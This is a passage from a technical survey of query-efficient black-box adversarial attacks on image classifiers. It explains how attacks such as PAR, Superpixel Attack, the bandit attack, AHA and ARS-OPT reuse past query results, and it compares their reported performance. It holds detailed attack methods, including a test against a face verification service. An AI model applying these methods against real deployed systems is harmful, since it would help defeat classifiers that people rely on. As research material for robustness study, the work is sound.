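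This particular failure is harmless because lazy selection still makes the same choices as plain greedy selection. The loss depends only on the sum of the pixels, so the pixel that raises the sum most has the largest gain at every stage. The gains grow because cross-entropy is almost flat while the classifier is confident and gets steeper as the probability of the correct label falls. They all grow together, so their ranking stays the same. *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (2014) lists a stable ranking among the reasons that lazy evaluation saves work.

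The method goes wrong when one block's gain rises relative to the others, which can happen when two changes reinforce each other. Alexanderian has an example with three sensors, two of which have correlated errors. Adding the third sensor raises the value of the second from 0.66 to 0.78. Two blocks of an image could interact in a similar way if the network responds strongly only when both change. An attacker can test one pair of blocks, a and b, by checking whether

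F(S ∪ {a, b}) − F(S ∪ {a}) − F(S ∪ {b}) + F(S) ≤ 0

Checking a pair takes up to four queries, and the result holds only for the current set S. An image with 192 blocks has 18,336 pairs, so checking them all is impractical.

A wrong bound can do more harm when it is negative. If a block's old gain was positive and has since grown, the attacker switches the block later than they should, but still reaches it as the blocks above it run out. If the old gain was negative, the attacker may never reach the block. For example, if block F's gain had risen from −0.10 to 0.20 after the attacker switched A and B, the run in the table would still have stopped at E.

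Moon and colleagues prove a weak bound for functions that are only approximately submodular. If the loss is submodular and non-negative, a local search that runs until no single switch helps finds a set S such that either S or its complement reaches at least a third of the best possible value. For other losses, they subtract a penalty from the best value before taking a third. The penalty is the worst pairwise violation of submodularity multiplied by a number that depends on the sets. With 192 blocks, that number is 9,168 if S and the best set each contain half of the blocks and share a quarter, so even a tiny violation can make the guarantee empty.

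Their experiment provides stronger support. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy selection generally reached a loss comparable to PGD's, even though PGD has full access to the network, and local search did slightly better than PGD.

### From large blocks to small ones

The attack limits the damage from old gains by discarding them quickly. For Inception-v3, the attacker begins with blocks of 32 × 32 pixels on a 256 × 256 grid, which makes 192 blocks over the three colours. Measuring them all would take 192 queries before the first change, so Moon and colleagues process them in batches of 64. For each batch, the attacker runs lazy selection, then measures every switched block again and undoes any switch that no longer helps. After the last batch, the attacker splits each block into four and starts again, so a block that failed at 32 pixels is retried as four blocks of 16 pixels.

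Each finer scale needs four times as many first measurements, rising from 768 to 3,072 to 12,288. The last figure exceeds the 10,000-query limit in the untargeted ImageNet tests, so the attacker can't finish a pass with four-pixel blocks.

The next table compares the attack with NES and with the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which carries a gradient estimate from one step to the next. The means include only successful attacks. The query limit was 20,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for the targeted attack.

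| Test | NES: success, mean queries | Bandit attack: success, mean queries | Parsimonious: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, ε = 8/255 | 29.5%, 2,872 | 38.6%, 1,877 | 48.0%, 1,261 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 80.3%, 1,660 | 94.9%, 1,030 | 98.5%, 722 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.01 | 48.2%, 3,598 | 72.4%, 2,318 | 81.3%, 2,141 |
| ImageNet, targeted, ε = 0.05 | 99.7%, 16,284 | 92.3%, 26,421 | 99.9%, 7,485 |

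Moon and colleagues also compared the attacks on only the images that NES fooled. At ε = 0.05, the parsimonious attack averaged 376 queries on these images, the bandit attack 603 and NES 1,660.

The parsimonious attack used a median of 237 queries at ε = 0.05. An attacker who switched half of the blocks would need nearly 400 queries to finish the coarsest scale, so the typical attack probably ended at that scale. The large blocks and full-sized changes may have contributed as much to its success as the stored gains did. To separate these effects, Moon and colleagues would have had to run the same attack with plain greedy selection.

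### Marking patches as settled

In a label-only attack, each answer is only a yes or a no, so the attacker can't use the record to rank regions by gain. PAR, the attack from *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (2021), starts from an image with enough random noise to fool the classifier and removes as much of the noise as it can. It uses the answers to mark patches as finished instead.

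The exact sensitivity of a patch would be the smallest share of its noise that the attacker has to keep. Finding this share by binary search would take about seven queries per patch, or nearly 1,400 for the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer. PAR instead tests each patch once, by trying to remove all of its noise, and records the results in two masks. One mask holds the ℓ2 size of the noise left in each patch. The other starts at 1 everywhere and changes to 0 where a removal has failed.

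1. Multiply the two masks and pick the patch with the largest product.
2. Remove all the noise in that patch and query the image.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the change and set the patch's noise size to zero. If the label is now correct, restore the noise and set the patch's entry in the second mask to 0.
4. When every product is zero, halve the patch size, fill in both masks afresh, and continue until the patches reach a minimum size or the queries run out.

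The second mask holds only zeros and ones, so the product is a patch's noise size if removal hasn't failed there and zero if it has. The attacker never queries a clean patch or repeats a failed removal at the same patch size.

For ImageNet, Shi and colleagues start with patches of 56 pixels and stop at 7. They report the average number of queries for several stopping points, and the differences between these averages show roughly how many patches the attacker tests at each size. The figures below are for a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16.

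| Patch size | Patches in the image | Patches tested, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 16 | 16 |
| 28 | 64 | 34 |
| 14 | 256 | 71 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 126 |

The whole search takes about 247 queries, compared with 1,360 for testing every patch at every size. About half of the largest patches lose all their noise in a single query each, and every such success removes up to 84 later tests. Starting with 14-pixel patches instead raises the search to 449 queries and leaves slightly more noise. After a second attack has used the rest of 1,000 queries, the median ℓ2 size is 9.2, compared with 8.6 when the search starts with the largest patches. Continuing the search down to single pixels takes 831 of the 1,000 queries and also leaves more noise (9.0), because each success at that scale removes almost none.

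### PAR as a starting point

PAR stops when the patches get too small, so Shi and colleagues pass its result to other label-only attacks, which refine it. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original image on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. R-Ti/16 is a very small transformer with convolutional first layers.

| Attack that follows | ViT-S/16: without PAR | ViT-S/16: with PAR | R-Ti/16: without PAR | R-Ti/16: with PAR |
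|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.5 (starting noise) | 4.33 | 8.08 (starting noise) | 1.55 |
| HopSkipJump | 16.4 | 3.64 | 4.37 | 1.52 |
| Boundary Attack | 7.96 | 3.54 | 2.44 | 1.30 |
| CAB | 2.36 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 0.69 |
| SurFree | 3.05 | 2.18 | 0.95 | 1.01 |

HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the class boundary from many labels, improves the most, with its distance falling from 16.4 to 3.6. Nearly all of that improvement comes from PAR, which alone reduces the distance to 4.3. The gain for CAB is more interesting because CAB already uses the current noise to sample some parts of the image more heavily, yet a better start still nearly halves its distance.

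SurFree's median distance is higher with PAR on R-Ti/16 (0.95 to 1.01), on ViT-B/16 (3.34 to 3.41), and on Inception-v3 with a set of smaller images (0.627 to 0.629). The mean distance still falls in all three cases, from 9.3 to 8.2 on ViT-B/16. PAR seems to help SurFree on the hard images, where a lot of noise remains, and to make little difference on a typical one. One column of results for another hybrid model looks somewhat suspicious, because six different attacks that start from PAR all have a median of exactly 2.218.

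Shi and colleagues break down how the queries were used in a test on R-Ti/16 with a total budget of 1,000. The attacker used 50 to find the starting noise and about 60 for PAR, leaving 890 for the second attack. PAR removed 0.673 of noise per query, compared with 0.035 to 0.044 for three attacks that ran without it. That comparison overstates PAR's advantage, because its 60 queries came first, when there was the most noise to remove. The improvement over the full run was smaller, with Boundary Attack going from 0.040 to 0.044 per query when it started from PAR.

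### Trying each region once per scale

Superpixel Attack, by Oe and colleagues, uses an even simpler record, a list of the superpixels not yet tried in each colour channel. The attacker first adds ε to every number in the image. They then repeatedly pick a random entry from the list, cross it off, flip the sign of the change in that region, and keep the flip if the loss doesn't fall. When the list is empty, they divide the image into up to four times as many superpixels and make a new list.

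The first query covers the whole image. The following lists hold up to 12, 48, 192 and 768 regions, so the attacker would start on the 768 after 253 queries and finish them at 1,021. Crossing off tested regions avoids many repeated queries. If the attacker instead drew from 192 regions at random for 192 queries, about 70 queries would be repeats and about 70 regions would go untested. The repeats would mostly fail, since flipping a rejected region again usually gives the same answer and flipping an accepted one again undoes a change that helped.

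The shape of the regions matters too. Oe and colleagues compute superpixels with SLIC, a clustering algorithm that groups pixels by

distance = colour difference + α · distance in the image

A large α gives plain squares, and a smaller one lets the borders follow the colours. They tried ten values of α between −1,000 and 1,000 on a ResNet-18, with 500 queries per image, and measured how much the colour varied inside each region and how compact the region was. Compactness is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, which is 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square. The attack succeeded most often with regions that were both compact and uniform in colour.

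All of these versions used the same search, so the difference comes from the regions. However, the comparison used only one network and one random seed. The result fits the earlier finding that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers tend to follow outlines, since superpixels usually stop at outlines while squares cross them.

Oe and colleagues then compared the attack with four earlier attacks on 19 ImageNet classifiers, most of them adversarially trained, using 5,000 images and ε = 4/255. At 100 queries, SignHunter, which flips horizontal bands of the image, was the best of the four on every model. At 1,000 queries, the parsimonious attack was the best of the four except on ResNet-18 and the standard PyTorch ResNet-50, where Square Attack did better, and on Wong's ResNet-50, where the two tied. The name before each model is the first author of the work that trained it. All figures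 are success rates in per cent.

| Classifier | Best earlier attack, 100 queries | Superpixel Attack, 100 queries | Best earlier attack, 1,000 queries | Superpixel Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, ResNet-50 | 50.86 | 53.86 | 56.62 | 59.96 |
| Engstrom, ResNet-50 | 42.92 | 45.26 | 48.92 | 51.84 |
| Salman, ResNet-50 | 41.98 | 44.44 | 46.96 | 50.16 |
| Salman, ResNet-18 | 52.58 | 56.06 | 58.72 | 61.98 |
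| Salman, WideResNet-50-2 | 37.82 | 39.84 | 42.94 | 44.86 |
| PyTorch, ResNet-50 | 50.08 | 47.52 | 84.64 | 87.28 |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-S12 | 32.36 | 33.86 | 37.44 | 39.66 |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-M12 | 31.06 | 32.84 | 36.04 | 37.64 |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-L12 | 30.66 | 32.32 | 35.32 | 37.02 |
| Singh, ViT-S | 31.40 | 33.48 | 35.50 | 37.58 |
| Singh, ViT-B | 27.56 | 29.22 | 31.02 | 32.56 |
| Singh, ConvNeXt-T | 30.64 | 32.78 | 34.88 | 37.12 |
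| Singh, ConvNeXt-S | 29.72 | 31.34 | 33.36 | 35.28 |
| Singh, ConvNeXt-B | 27.38 | 28.86 | 30.78 | 32.44 |
| Singh, ConvNeXt-L | 25.94 | 26.94 | 29.24 | 30.64 |
| Liu, ConvNeXt-B | 26.84 | 28.36 | 30.32 | 31.94 |
| Liu, ConvNeXt-L | 25.78 | 26.88 | 28.92 | 30.20 |
| Liu, Swin-B | 27.20 | 28.88 | 30.88 | 32.60 |
| Liu, Swin-L | 24.62 | 26.06 | 28.18 | 29.90 |

The average gain is 1.65 points at 100 queries and 2.10 at 1,000. The only loss is on the PyTorch ResNet-50 at 100 queries. Oe and colleagues report it as 2.52 points, but their success rates differ by 2.56. SignHunter is quick on that network, but Superpixel Attack overtakes it well before 1,000 queries.

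Gains of about two points are more significant than they look, because the rates include images that each classifier got wrong before the attack, and none of these attacks adds many errors on hardened classifiers. Giving Superpixel Attack ten times as many queries raised its average rate from 35.7% to 42.1%, and nearly a third of that rise came from the PyTorch ResNet-50.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from crossing regions off, because Superpixel Attack also uses a different loss from the parsimonious attack and acts on each query result immediately instead of first measuring 64 blocks.

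Random order may be the weakest part of the method. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) ranks the superpixels before changing any. It hides random subsets of the image, queries the classifier on each version, and scores each superpixel by the classifier's average confidence when that superpixel was visible. Each query thus gives information about every visible superpixel. The attacker then changes the highest-scoring superpixels first, a few at a time. Against Inception-v3 on 1,000 images, SPARC succeeded 99.6% of the time with an average of 72 queries, including those for the ranking. In the same study, Superpixel Attack succeeded on 87.2% of images, and the parsimonious attack on 96.5% with 997 queries.

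These figures overstate the value of ranking because SPARC can concentrate strong changes in a few regions, which the parsimonious attack can't do. SPARC limits the ℓ1 and ℓ2 size of the perturbation but not the largest change to any single input value. In targeted attacks, SPARC succeeded on only 65.7% of images.

### When a settled region needs another query

Skipping a query assumes that its result would match the earlier one. In PAR this is usually safe, because removing noise tends to bring the image closer to its correct label, so a removal that failed early should fail later too. But some of the random noise favours the correct label. Suppose that the wrong label leads by 0.30, that the noise in patch A adds 0.35 to the lead, and that the noise in patch B reduces it by 0.10. Removing A first gives a lead of −0.05, so the attacker marks A as failed. Removing B then raises the lead to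 0.40, and the wrong label would now still lead by 0.05 if the attacker removed A. But the attacker skips A until the patch size halves and the masks are reset, and can then remove it in quarters.

Clearing the marks at each new scale limits how old a mark can get, but the limit grows as the regions shrink. In PAR, a mark lasts for at most 16 queries at the first patch size and around 126 at the last. In Superpixel Attack, it can last for 12 queries on the first list and for 768 on the list that takes up most of a 1,000-query attack. If the attacker rejects a region at the start of that longer list, it doesn't try the region again within the budget, although hundreds of other regions may change afterward. The parsimonious attack also never retries a rejected block on the many images that it fools at its coarsest scale.

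An attacker should retest a rejected region only when it is more likely to help than an untried one. If one in four untried regions helps and one in twenty rejected regions has become useful since its test, the attacker should finish the untried ones first. Towards the end of an attack on small regions, retesting can become the better choice, because untried regions help less often and the oldest rejections are less reliable.

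An attacker who sees scores can also tell which rejected flips are worth retrying. A flip that lowered the loss by 0.001 needs only a slight change elsewhere in the image to become useful, while one that lowered it by 0.2 will probably stay harmful. Superpixel Attack gets this number with every query but discards it after deciding whether to keep the flip. Storing it would take no extra queries, and the attacker could use it to retry the flips that barely lowered the loss before moving on to smaller regions. A label-only attacker doesn't see the loss and can only go by the age of the mark.

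## Carrying a gradient estimate from step to step

The attacks described so far store a separate result for each region, wave or pixel. An attacker can instead combine all the query results into one vector, a running estimate of the gradient, and move the image along it. Each new result shifts the estimate a little, and the attacker never has to look up an old one.

### What one batch of queries reveals

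NES, which *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) brought to image classifiers, builds a gradient estimate from one batch of queries and then discards it. The attacker considers the average loss over a cloud of random images around x. If the cloud has width σ, the gradient of that average is

(1/σ) · average of L(x + σu, y)·u

where u is a vector of normally distributed random numbers. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier version of the same work, gives the derivation. The attacker queries k of these images and averages the results. Subtracting the unaltered image's loss from each answer leaves the expected result unchanged, because the vectors u average to zero. Each term is then roughly (g·u)u, where g is the true gradient. A query therefore measures the gradient along one random direction, and the estimate adds up the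 directions, weighted by the measurements.

With k measurements and d unknowns, many gradients fit the answers. The standard choice is least squares, which here picks the shortest vector that fits them all. If the rows of a matrix A are the random directions, scaled to a length of about 1, and y holds the measurements, the two estimates are

NES: Aᵀy   least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

The extra factor corrects for overlap between the directions. Random directions in 268,203 dimensions barely overlap, so AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the estimates are nearly the same. With 100 directions, the estimates' inner products with the true gradient should differ by at most about 4%.

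Ilyas and colleagues prove a formal version of this, but their bound is too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. For an image of 300,000 numbers and 100 queries, it allows the inner products to differ by up to 5/4·‖g‖², while they are typically about 0.0003·‖g‖².

They also show that least squares has the lowest variance of any estimator that fits the answers if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, express the limit as a cosine similarity. After the attacker measures q directions, the best estimate is the projection of the gradient onto them, and its squared cosine with the true gradient averages q/d. For Inception-v3, 100 queries give a cosine of about 0.019, and reaching 0.2 would take more than 10,000.

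A different formula can't improve on this, so reducing the number of queries further requires prior information. Ilyas and colleagues use the similarity between successive gradients and the similarity between neighbouring pixels.

### The bandit attack

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only how well that action did. In the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the action is a guess at the gradient, and the score is the guess's inner product with the true gradient. The attacker keeps the guess in a vector v. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack runs as follows.

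1. Set every entry of v to zero.
2. Draw a random vector u.
3. Query two images on opposite sides of the current guess, x + τ(v + δu) and x + τ(v − δu), where τ and δ are small.
4. Subtract the second loss from the first, divide by τδ and multiply by u. Call the result Δ.
5. Add η·Δ to v, where η sets how quickly the guess changes.
6. Move the image a distance h along v and bring it back within the budget if necessary. Return to step 2 until the label is wrong.

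If the loss is close to linear, the guess v cancels out of the subtraction in step 4, and Δ is about 2(g·u)u. That is the NES estimate from a single direction. After n rounds the vector is therefore

v ≈ 2η · Σ (gₜ·uₜ)uₜ

where the sum covers every round since the attack began. The NES attacker starts a new sum after each image step, while the bandit attacker keeps adding to the old one. With the settings for the ℓ∞ limit, NES uses 100 queries per image step, and the bandit attack uses two.

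If the gradient stayed the same, the sum would keep improving as an estimate of it. After 500 rounds (1,000 queries), its cosine with the gradient would be about 0.043, compared with 0.019 for each NES batch. But the gradient changes direction, and v keeps old terms at full weight. If the gradient lost a tenth of its similarity at every step and had no lasting component, only about the last ten rounds would help, and the older ones would add noise. The attack would then do worse than NES. It does better, which suggests that much of the gradient persists, perhaps because the budget stops the image from moving far.

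Under an ℓ∞ limit, Ilyas and colleagues keep every entry of v between −1 and 1 with a multiplicative update. Their formula simplifies to

v = tanh(η · ΣΔ)

so the attacker still keeps a running sum but squeezes it into the allowed range. An entry close to 1 or −1 needs strong contrary evidence before it changes sign.

In the tiled version, u and v hold only about 7,500 tile values, and the attacker enlarges them to image size before each query. In the idealised case, 500 rounds would now give a cosine of about 0.25 with the tiled gradient. The cosine with the full gradient would be lower, because tiling discards fine detail.

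The published pseudocode for the attack has a sign error that implementers need to correct. It defines the quantity to minimise as the negative inner product but adds its gradient to v instead of subtracting it, which would push the image towards its correct label. It also moves the image before the first queries, when v is still zero and has no direction.

### Why the mean hides the saving

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3 with 10,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the results under an ℓ∞ limit. The last column, calculated from the others, counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

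| Attack | Failures | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries, images that NES solved | Mean queries, counting failures as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| Bandit, memory only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,734 |
| Bandit, memory and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,526 |

On the images that NES solved, memory reduced the mean number of queries by 30%, and adding tiles reduced it by a further 42%. The mean over each attack's own successes still rises from 1,735 to 1,781 with memory, because the attack with memory also solved about half of the images on which NES failed, and these harder images took more queries. If it solved every image that NES did, the additional ones took about 5,900 queries each.

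Under an ℓ2 limit, memory alone saved less. On the images that NES solved, it cut the mean from 2,938 queries to 2,421, or 18%, and adding tiles cut it to 999. The paper's text describes the combined gain as fivefold, but these figures give just under threefold.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the tiled attack on two other networks without changing its settings. On a ResNet-50 under the ℓ∞ limit, it averaged 722 queries and failed on 3.4% of images, while NES averaged 1,397 and failed on 10.4%. On VGG-16 under the ℓ2 limit, it failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. Carrying the estimate between steps adds settings such as η and δ, and values that suit one network can work poorly on another.

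### Testing the last estimate

In the bandit attack, the attacker never checks whether v still points the right way. Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*, proposed a method that does. At each step the attacker measures the gradient along q random directions and also along p, the direction of the last estimate. The new estimate is

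ĝ = (g·p)p + Σ (g·uᵢ)uᵢ

after adjusting the directions so that they are all at right angles. If p has become useless, its measured slope is near zero and it drops out of the estimate. An outdated record therefore costs one query per step.

Cheng and colleagues calculated how much this helps. If D is the squared cosine between p and the current gradient, the expected squared cosine of the new estimate is

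C = D + q/(d − 1) · (1 − D)

This is never lower than the q/d that the attacker would get without memory. How large D can be depends on the step size. Suppose the gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. The ideal step size is then 1/M, and if the attacker uses a fraction r of it,

D ≥ (1 − r)² · C_previous

With the ideal step (r = 1), the formula gives a lower bound of zero, because a full step uses up the available gain along the old direction and the next gradient can be at right angles to it. With a tenth of the ideal step, the last estimate keeps at least 81% of its squared cosine. Repeating the calculation over many steps of this size gives a C that settles at about 5.3 times its value without memory.

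The shorter steps cancel that advantage, so progress per step is about the same as for an attacker with no memory and the ideal step size. In this analysis, memory makes up for steps that are too short but doesn't improve on a well-tuned attack. Real attackers rarely know the ideal step size, however, and M describes the most sharply curved part of the loss. Where the loss is smoother, a step based on M is too short, and memory can save queries.

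Cheng and colleagues use this to prove a convergence guarantee for smooth, convex functions, but it applies only after more than d/q steps. For Inception-v3 with q = 20, that is over 13,000 steps and 280,000 queries, more than it takes to measure a whole gradient by finite differences. The evidence for ordinary attacks therefore has to come from experiments.

The table gives the median number of queries in their targeted, score-based attack on 500 MNIST digits with q = 20. The accelerated versions add a form of momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

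| Step size | No memory | Last estimate reused | Accelerated, no memory | Accelerated, last estimate reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 777 | 484 | 735 | 484 |
| 0.1 | 1,596 | 572 | 1,386 | 550 |
| 0.05 | not reported | 704 | not reported | 726 |

At a step size of 0.2, reusing the last gradient estimate reduced the number of queries by 38%. Halving the step size to 0.1 doubled the number of queries without reuse but raised it by only 18% with reuse, as the theory predicts. The attack without reuse did better at 0.2 than at 0.1, and the table includes no larger step, so tuning that attack further might have narrowed the difference somewhat. An MNIST image also has only 784 pixels, so 20 random directions capture far more of the gradient than they would on ImageNet.

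Newer methods keep the old measurements as well as the estimate they produced. ZoAR, from *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025), reuses past queries in each new estimate. In an attack on an MNIST classifier, it was 5.92 times as fast as a basic method without reuse. ZoVH, from *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026), also estimates the loss's curvature. In a similar test, it was four times as fast as the basic method, or three times as fast when it didn't reuse queries, so reuse removed about a quarter of the iterations. Both papers measure speed in iterations, not queries, and both tests used small images.

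### A running mean for label-only attacks

A label-only attacker sees no scores and so can't measure a slope. Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, nevertheless build a running vector from these answers. Their attack, AHA, comes from the group that designed PPBA. The attacker starts from an image of the target class and moves it towards the original image x₀ in steps of

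x ← x + α·(x₀ − x) + β·‖x₀ − x‖·η/‖η‖

The α term pulls the image straight towards the original, and the β term moves it in a random direction η to find a way around the boundary. Older attacks draw η evenly around zero. AHA draws it around a mean μ, which the attacker updates after every query:

μ ← (1 − γ)μ + γη if the image keeps the target label
μ ← (1 − γ)μ − γη if it does not

If the decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image, successful and failed queries are both informative, because a direction that worked should work again and the opposite of a failed direction should be better than a random one.

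Li and colleagues set γ to 0.01. If η is split into μ and fresh noise z, a successful query changes μ to μ + 0.01z, so earlier answers keep their full weight. A failed query changes it to 0.98μ − 0.01z, which reduces their weight by 2%. If a quarter of the queries succeed, an answer loses half its weight after about 46 queries, a short time in an attack of 20,000 queries. In the bandit vector under an ℓ2 limit, by contrast, old answers never lose weight.

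The attacker also adjusts α, which controls the pull towards the original image. For each query, they divide the actual reduction in distance by the expected reduction, counting failures as zero. Every 30 queries, they multiply α by (r̄ + 0.8)², where r̄ is the average of these ratios, so α grows when r̄ is above 0.2 and shrinks when it is below.

Li and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance after 20,000 queries. The Evolutionary Attack learns how much to vary each pixel, but only from successful queries.

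| Target | AHA | SurFree | Evolutionary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6.01 | 6.58 | 8.31 | 11.83 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.20 | 8.45 | 8.24 | 12.01 |
| Inception-v3 | 10.98 | 14.08 | 14.49 | 32.15 |

The paper claims a reduction of at least 24.3% over the second-best attack, with the Evolutionary Attack as the second best. But SurFree came second on VGG-16 and Inception-v3, where AHA's lead is 9% and 22%, respectively.

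In a further test on the ResNet-50, an attacker who learned only from successes ended at a distance of 7.47, one who learned only from failures at 6.95, and one who used both at 6.20. Failures are more useful in total because they make up over 70% of queries. A second test on the same model found a larger gain from sampling η on a grid with a sixteenth as many numbers as the image. Without the grid, the distance was 10.82. Li and colleagues did not test a version with μ fixed at zero, so the full contribution of the memory is unknown.

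In an attack on the face verification service Face++, using 10 pairs of faces and 5,000 queries per pair, AHA reached a mean distance of 10.9, compared with 14.5 for the Evolutionary Attack.

### Searching for the shortest ray

Some label-only attacks minimize a continuous quantity f(θ), the distance from the original image to the class boundary along direction θ. Each measurement of f requires a binary search with several queries, so estimating its gradient from many directions takes a large number of queries.

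*Sign-OPT* (2019) reduces the number of queries to one per direction. The attacker turns θ slightly towards a random direction u and queries the image at the old distance f(θ). If the label is still correct, the boundary is farther away in the new direction, and if it's wrong, the boundary is closer. The gradient estimate adds the random directions for which the boundary is farther and subtracts those for which it is closer. The paper reports 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier methods.

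Discarding the size of each slope has a modest effect on accuracy. According to Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, the expected squared cosine with the true gradient is

C = (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

when the random directions are at right angles. For large q, this is about 64% of the q/d that exact slopes would give.

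Ma and colleagues' Prior-OPT attack adds directions from surrogate models. A surrogate's distance to its own boundary also comes from a binary search, so the attacker can't differentiate it directly. Instead, the attacker fixes the distance and differentiates the surrogate's score margin at that point, which gives a gradient in the same or opposite direction as the distance's gradient. The search uses only the surrogate, so it takes no queries to the target.

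The attacker then spends extra queries on measuring the target's slope along each surrogate direction, and one more measurement on the combined random estimate. If the surrogate direction has a cosine of a with the true gradient, the expected squared cosine becomes

a² + C′·(1 − a²)

where C′ is the value of C for the remaining random directions. This has the same form as Cheng and colleagues' formula for reusing the last estimate. The difference is how large the first term can be. On an Inception-sized image, a surrogate with a cosine of only 0.1 is worth about 4,200 one-query random directions. A last estimate can contain only what earlier queries have already measured.

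The careful measurement matters when the surrogate is good. Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that uses fewer queries, gives the surrogate direction only a plus or minus sign, as it does every other direction. With 199 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image, it beats Sign-OPT only if the surrogate's cosine lies between 0.014 and 0.611. Above that range, the random directions outweigh a surrogate direction that is already almost correct.

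### Momentum and a look-ahead step

Sign-OPT starts a new gradient estimate at every step, so it carries forward only the current direction, θ. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARS-OPT, which also carries a vector, m, that accumulates past estimates. Both θ and m start as the initial direction. Each step has three parts.

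1. Mix the two vectors to get a look-ahead direction, θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm.
2. Estimate the gradient of f at θ̃. Query q random directions for their signs, add them up into one unit vector, and measure the slope along it. The slope times that vector is g₁. Dividing g₁ by C gives g₂, which has the correct length on average.
3. Update both vectors:

θ ← θ̃ − g₁/M̂
m ← m − (ζ/α)·g₂

M̂ is an upper estimate of how fast the gradient of f can change, and ζ = C²/M̂. The mixing weight α satisfies α² = ζγ(1 − α), where γ is multiplied by 1 − α after each step.

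Both updates point the same way and differ only in length. Late in an attack, α falls roughly as 2/t at step t, so the weight 1/α on each new estimate grows and recent estimates count more in m. Measuring the slope at θ̃, near where the accumulated motion is heading, lets the attacker correct the course before overshooting.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the algorithm and a smooth, convex f, the gap to the best distance is O(1/T²) after T steps, compared with O((ln T)/T) for a variant of Sign-OPT. Taking ten times as many steps reduces the first bound about a hundredfold and the second less than tenfold.

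However, f can't be convex unless it is constant. It depends only on the direction of θ, so making θ longer or shorter leaves it unchanged. Take two directions a and b, and shrink b by a factor c. Convexity requires that

f((a + cb)/2) ≤ (f(a) + f(b))/2

As c approaches zero, the left side approaches f(a), so f(a) can't exceed f(b). Swapping a and b gives the reverse inequality, so the distances must be equal. The theorem therefore explains the design of the update but doesn't guarantee how fast a real attack will improve.

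### Separating momentum from surrogates

PARS-OPT combines ARS-OPT's momentum with Prior-OPT's surrogate directions. The table compares the four attacks by mean ℓ2 distance at fixed query budgets, with two surrogates for each attack that uses them. Inception-v4 is a successor to Inception-v3, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

| Target | Queries | Sign-OPT (neither) | ARS-OPT (momentum) | Prior-OPT (surrogates) | PARS-OPT (both) |
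|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 2,000 | 48.23 | 46.60 | 13.42 | 9.91 |
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 10,000 | 8.79 | 9.30 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Swin, untargeted | 2,000 | 53.40 | 41.91 | 17.98 | 12.73 |
| Swin, untargeted | 10,000 | 9.90 | 7.21 | 4.90 | 3.23 |
| CLIP, untargeted | 10,000 | 35.71 | 24.02 | 10.43 | 8.38 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 20,000 | 16.28 | 12.69 | 17.98 | 12.32 |
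| Swin, targeted | 20,000 | 19.95 | 6.96 | 18.33 | 6.90 |

In untargeted attacks, surrogates help much more than momentum, especially early on. Momentum makes the result slightly worse on Inception-v4 at 10,000 queries and reduces the distance by about a quarter to a third on Swin and CLIP. In long targeted attacks, momentum helps more than surrogates. On Swin, momentum alone cuts the distance by 65%, while surrogates alone cut it by 8%. On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT ends up behind Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate.

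Surrogates also help little unless they resemble the target. In untargeted attacks on Swin with 10,000 queries, Ma and colleagues found that adding a ResNet-50 reduced the distance only from 9.90 to 9.62. Adding ConViT, a transformer like Swin, reduced it to 4.90, and using five surrogates reduced it to 2.58.

Part of the gap between Prior-OPT and ARS-OPT could come from how they choose step sizes rather than from momentum. Prior-OPT uses a line search, trying several lengths, as ray-search attacks usually do, whereas ARS-OPT uses a fixed 1/M̂. The results also concern ℓ2 distance, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that attacks of this kind still struggle on large images, particularly under ℓ∞ limits.

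Reducing the number of unknowns helped ARS-OPT at least as much as momentum did in most of these cases. When Xu and colleagues drew its random directions from a grid of 56 × 56 × 3 values, the untargeted distance on Inception-v4 at 10,000 queries fell from 9.30 to 3.92, without a surrogate model. In the targeted attack on Swin at 20,000 queries, the distance fell from 6.96 to 3.79, the best result of any method they tested. AHA, which also uses a smaller grid, reached 13.72 in the same test. Xu and colleagues don't report Sign-OPT on that 56 × 56 × 3 grid, so how much momentum helps in a small search space remains untested.

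## How much the record saves compared with random search

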